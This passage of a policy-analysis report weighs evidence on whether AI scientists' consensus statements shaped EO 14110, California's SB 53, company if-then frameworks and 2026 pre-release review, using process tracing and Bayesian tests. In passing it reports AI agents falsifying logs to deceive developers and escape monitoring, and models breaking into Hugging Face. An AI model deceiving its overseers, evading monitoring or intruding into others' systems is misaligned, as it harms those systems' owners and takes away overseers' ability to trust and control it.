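| Licensing and power to halt | Filing; orders to suspend services | Binding and in force | Partial: controls public services, not development |
| If-then commitments | Shanghai AI Laboratory framework | Voluntary | Partial: clear thresholds, but few companies apply them publicly |
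| One-third of research budgets | No target share | Not attempted | None |
| Requirements that tighten with capability | Risk grading in the Governance Framework | Voluntary | Nominal: no duty begins automatically |

The industry commitments of December 2024 would score "voluntary", and their match with the recommendation on if-then commitments would be nominal because they contain no capability thresholds. The incident channel with the United States is "pending" and partially matches the request for institutions that support international agreements.

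## Whether the statements caused the adoption

Chinese standards officials had warned about self-replicating AI shortly before the scientists drew their red lines in Beijing, so at least that part of China's guidance did not come from the red lines. Western measures can also contain what the scientists asked for without having been influenced by them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar warning from research on regulators, that a rule that suits one group does not prove that the group captured the agency.

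### How to test a claim of influence

A statement can influence only officials who still have time to change their plans, and this timing is the easiest thing to check. Matching wording is better evidence of influence when it is unusual. Many people write "third-party audit", but if a statute required one-third of research budgets to go to safety, that figure would almost certainly have come from the scientists. Drafters can also cite a statement or testify about what persuaded them. The hardest part is estimating what they would have done if the scientists had said nothing.

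Citations can overstate a document's influence on a decision. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, which helped them build a record they could defend in court. Officials may likewise cite a scientific paper to support a decision they have already made.

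Political scientists combine such evidence through process tracing. They set out the steps by which a cause would have produced an outcome, then look for the traces each step should have left. Failing a "hoop test" rules out a claim, and passing a "smoking-gun test" nearly proves it. The opposite result on either test is only weak evidence.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a scientists' statement caused a law. The hoop test is whether the drafters could have read the statement in time. The chance of passing is 95% if the statement caused the law and 60% if it did not. The smoking gun is a drafting note that credits the statement. The chance of finding one is 20% if the statement caused the law and 1% if it did not. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by the ratio of those chances, so finding the note gives

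(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.20 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 8.6,

or odds of about 9 to 1.

| Test | Belief after passing | Belief after failing |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters could have read the statement in time | 40% | 5% |
| A drafting note credits the statement | 90% | 26% |

### Earlier sources of the same requests

The Future of Life Institute published a policy brief in April 2023, six months before the first version of the scientists' paper. Six of the brief's seven recommendations have a counterpart in the 2024 paper: outside audits, control over computing power, national agencies, liability, protection against model leaks, and funding for safety research. The seventh, on labelling AI-generated content, does not. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and Hadfield and two other writers had already suggested a national registry.

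Experts also agree widely on several of these measures. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists about 27 measures collected from existing literature. Depending on the type of risk, 70–91% thought incident reporting and sharing security information would be effective, compared with 62–87% for outside audits before release and 66–75% for whistleblower protection. A legislator could have heard much the same advice from almost any of these specialists.

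Each additional voice then makes less difference. Suppose five groups independently request audits, and each has a 20% chance of persuading a legislator. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Without one of the groups, the figure would still be 59%, so that group adds only eight percentage points. If it had been the only group asking, it would have added 20.

Governments have mostly adopted the paper's requests that many other people were also making, so its more distinctive requests are the best evidence of whether it had influence. These include a one-third share for safety research, which no government or leading developer has accepted, and legal requirements that tighten automatically when a model reaches a capability milestone, which no law fully provides.

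### Executive Order 14110

The timing makes it unlikely that the paper influenced President Biden's order. He signed it six days after the paper's first version appeared, and by then his officials had been drafting it for months. The administration had also secured voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies that July. The paper could have influenced the order only if officials had seen a draft well in advance, and there is no known record of that.

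Earlier warnings had more time to influence policy. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with some of the experts who signed. Many hoped to push governments to act. The roboticist Alan Winfield told the interviewers, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Another signatory doubted that governments understood technology except as a source of tax revenue. Bengio and Russell also testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

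This evidence shows that scientists tried to influence Washington and had time to do so. But officials had also seen for themselves, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, how quickly AI was improving, so the order could plausibly have followed without the letter.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 is the best documented of the four outcomes. The working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its advice in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report cites the 2024 paper for a general remark about the importance of context, but not in its chapters on transparency, incident reporting and thresholds, the subjects that became the core of the law.

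They relied much more on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. Seven of the 2024 paper's twenty-five authors contributed to it, including Hinton, Yao, Song and Russell. Bommasani and colleagues write that they "build directly upon" it, and they quote its account of the "evidence dilemma". They give the gaps in the evidence as their reason for exploring public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. This is close to conclusive evidence of influence, because the drafters name their source and explain how it led to their advice. But the International AI Safety Report recommends no policies, so the Californian drafters took only the problem from it and chose the remedy themselves.

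The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, says the bill "seeks to implement the recommendations" of the working group. It quotes Bengio's report on its opening page and later cites the 2023 statement in which several hundred experts called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It does not cite the 2024 paper when describing the risks or the bill's transparency duties.

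Song, who co-wrote the paper, was also a senior adviser to the working group, and co-authors Bengio and Hadfield reviewed its March 2025 draft. The final version added material on safety cases, which the 2024 paper had recommended. But the group received over 60 other submissions and summarised the feedback without naming anyone, so outsiders can't tell whose comment prompted the change.

Bengio also addressed the Assembly committee that handled the bill. His slides, *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, cite evidence from May 2025 and call for transparency about safety protocols, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluations and compulsory liability insurance. SB 53 requires transparency about safety protocols and a narrow form of whistleblower protection. It makes companies disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any or to carry liability insurance.

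Fei-Fei Li, the best-known scientific critic of SB 1047, was one of the working group's three leaders. Scientists clearly shaped SB 53, but they did not all want the same law, and the result is closer to what Li could accept than to SB 1047, which Bengio and Hinton had campaigned for.

Companies had a strong influence on the final text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns":

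| | July version, with the committee's amendments | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue test for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Definition of a large developer | Attorney General could update it | Only the legislature can change it |

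Several of these cuts removed or weakened measures the scientists had requested. The July wording would also have made it harder for OpenAI to argue that its agents' falsified logs were not a reportable incident, because deceiving a developer to escape monitoring counted as one even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk.

The companies also provided much of the law's content. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as creating "a level playing field" by codifying voluntary commitments. A developer that already had a safety framework had a reason to support the bill, as Anthropic did, because its competitors would have to write one too.

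Drafting records might show how much each side influenced the law. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the committee released letters from dozens of organisations and companies but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It withheld those under a legal exemption that permitted this but did not require it.

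California would probably have passed some kind of transparency law without the 2024 paper, because Wiener was already committed to legislation and leading companies had published frameworks. Newsom might not have convened a scientific working group, however, if prominent scientists had not campaigned for SB 1047 and made a simple veto harder to defend. The explanation that their campaign influenced him fits the sequence of events, but nobody in his office has publicly confirmed it.

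### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind five weeks before the first version of the scientists' paper appeared, so the paper can't have caused it. Company practice may instead have influenced the scientists' recommendation.

A request from the British government explains the spread of frameworks more directly than the paper does. The government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. It then co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea and helped to obtain sixteen companies' signatures on the Seoul commitments. The paper could also have had an influence, because its October 2023 version contained the request for frameworks seven months before the companies signed.

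Scientists may also have influenced Google DeepMind through their ties to the company. Bengio, Song and colleagues disclosed that one co-author, Jeff Clune, advised the company and that another, Anca Dragan, had joined it after they wrote the paper. Google DeepMind published its framework three days before the *Science* version appeared. These ties show that two co-authors had access to the company, but not that either persuaded it to adopt a framework.

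The scientists also wanted regulators to base industry-wide standards on the best company commitments. SB 53 partly did this by making published frameworks binding, but it did not require every company to match the best one. Wiener could have got this idea from the frameworks themselves.

### The return to review before release

The Trump administration repealed Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025 and then, in June 2026, created its own process for examining models before release. Scientists had been asking for earlier and deeper access for years, so the timing is consistent with their statements having caused the change, but the content of the June 2026 order fits another explanation better.

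The order's benchmark measures only hacking, one of the five dangerous capabilities that Bengio, Song and colleagues wanted auditors to look for. The order also puts an intelligence agency in charge and gives trusted companies time to strengthen critical infrastructure. These choices fit a concern about cyberattacks better than an effort to follow the 2024 paper, which would have meant testing for more dangers and probably using outside auditors.

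By then, AI models had become a more immediate security problem. Ziosi and colleagues describe how hypothetical risks became documented ones in the year after SB 53 passed. The best-known incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, can't explain the June order because it didn't happen until July. Officials' knowledge of the models' abilities explains the order better than any public accident does.

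The administration had also shown little deference to the scientists. Four months before the order, it declined to endorse the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scientists may have helped indirectly by arguing for government testing, which gave Washington some experienced evaluators by 2026. But an administration that feared a foreign cyberattack could have turned to the National Security Agency without their help.

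The evidence of scientific influence is stronger for the congressional bills of autumn 2026, because Representative Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, named experts' warnings among his reasons for the bill. However, he also had a political reason to mention scientists.

### Authors in government work

Scientists can influence regulation by helping to write it, even if no one reads the statements they signed. Bengio chaired the European working group on technical risk mitigation, which helped write the safety chapter of the EU code of practice. The chapter includes outside evaluation and detailed reports to the regulator, both close to what he had recommended. He influenced it more by helping to write it than by persuading others, although other experts, companies and the Commission also shaped the text, and the AI Act had already fixed its main subjects.

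The paper did not give Yoshua Bengio his standing with governments. He had won the Turing Award in 2018, and Britain announced at the Bletchley summit, nine days after the paper's first version appeared, that he would lead the International AI Safety Report. Governments probably chose him for his reputation, which also gave the paper its authority. If he then brought the same ideas to the paper and the code, the two documents would agree even if no European official had read the paper.

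Song's influence may be wider than her formal roles suggest. She advised California's working group in 2025 and Carnegie's study of how to carry out SB 53 in 2026. Ziosi and colleagues write that California's law inspired those in New York and Illinois, so a suggestion that California accepted could end up in three states' laws. Hadfield reviewed the working group's draft and later advised Newsom on strengthening the law. The four Chinese co-authors had comparable access in Beijing and Shanghai.

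*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) thanks Bengio in its acknowledgments for the "special role he has played" in connecting AI research and policy, and names Song, Hadfield and Russell among the people who shaped its author's views. These acknowledgments are evidence of a close network in which it is often impossible to say who had an idea first.

### Evidence from other regulation

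Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 public comments responding to 40 federal requests for views on AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than those from other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. Academics would therefore have an advantage if evidence alone determined policy.

Some earlier studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Others used computers to compare large numbers of comments with the resulting rules, and found weak links at best between what people requested and what agencies did. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Scientists can supply both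 when they help write a code or an official report, but a short consensus paper contains little of either.

Bommasani and colleagues draw similar lessons from tobacco and climate change. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first American rule, in 1966, required only a warning that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that single line in place of a stronger warning. On climate change, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, yet the industry kept telling the public that the science was uncertain.

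In both cases scientists identified the danger early, while companies delayed or weakened the response. SB 53 followed a similar pattern in a single summer, with a scientific report in June and lighter duties by September. The comparison is limited because tobacco companies hid what they knew, whereas several AI companies publish alarming test results about their own models, and some support regulation. Bommasani and colleagues also caution that AI companies' motives may differ from those of the companies in their historical cases.

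### Rival causes and grades

Public opinion does not explain the details of any of these measures well. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. A legislator could read those figures as support for acting, but not as a demand for quarterly risk summaries. Scientists' warnings may also have made people more worried, in which case public opinion would be one way the scientists had an effect.

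Resignations and protests by company staff matter most as an explanation for whistleblower protection. Bommasani and colleagues cite the "Right to Warn" letter in their section on whistleblowers, where they also suggest protecting people who report dangers even when no law has been broken. Three of the 2024 paper's authors had endorsed the letter, so the scientists can claim some of the credit. SB 1047 had also included whistleblower protections, so California's legislators already knew of the idea.

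The grades below separate the 2024 paper, including its first version, from scientists' wider work in warnings, official reports and advisory roles.

| Outcome | Hoop test | Smoking gun | Evidence for the paper | Evidence for scientists' wider work | Leading rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The paper fails on timing; earlier warnings pass | None known | Almost none | Weak | Officials' own work after ChatGPT |
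| SB 53 | Passes | Partial: the drafters explain how they built on the Bengio-led report | Weak | Moderate for the law's design, weak for its final strength | Company practice and lobbying |
| If-then commitments | The paper fails for the first framework, passes for later ones | None known | Almost none for the origin, weak for the spread | Weak | Anthropic's example and British diplomacy |
| Pre-release review in 2026 | Passes on timing, but the content fits poorly | None known | Weak | Weak | Models' hacking abilities |

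New documents could change some of these grades. The White House is withholding a draft executive order from May 2026, and the California committee has not released any correspondence with Wiener's office. A drafting note in either set of records that credited the scientists would be stronger evidence of their influence than any number of similarities between their requests and the final texts.
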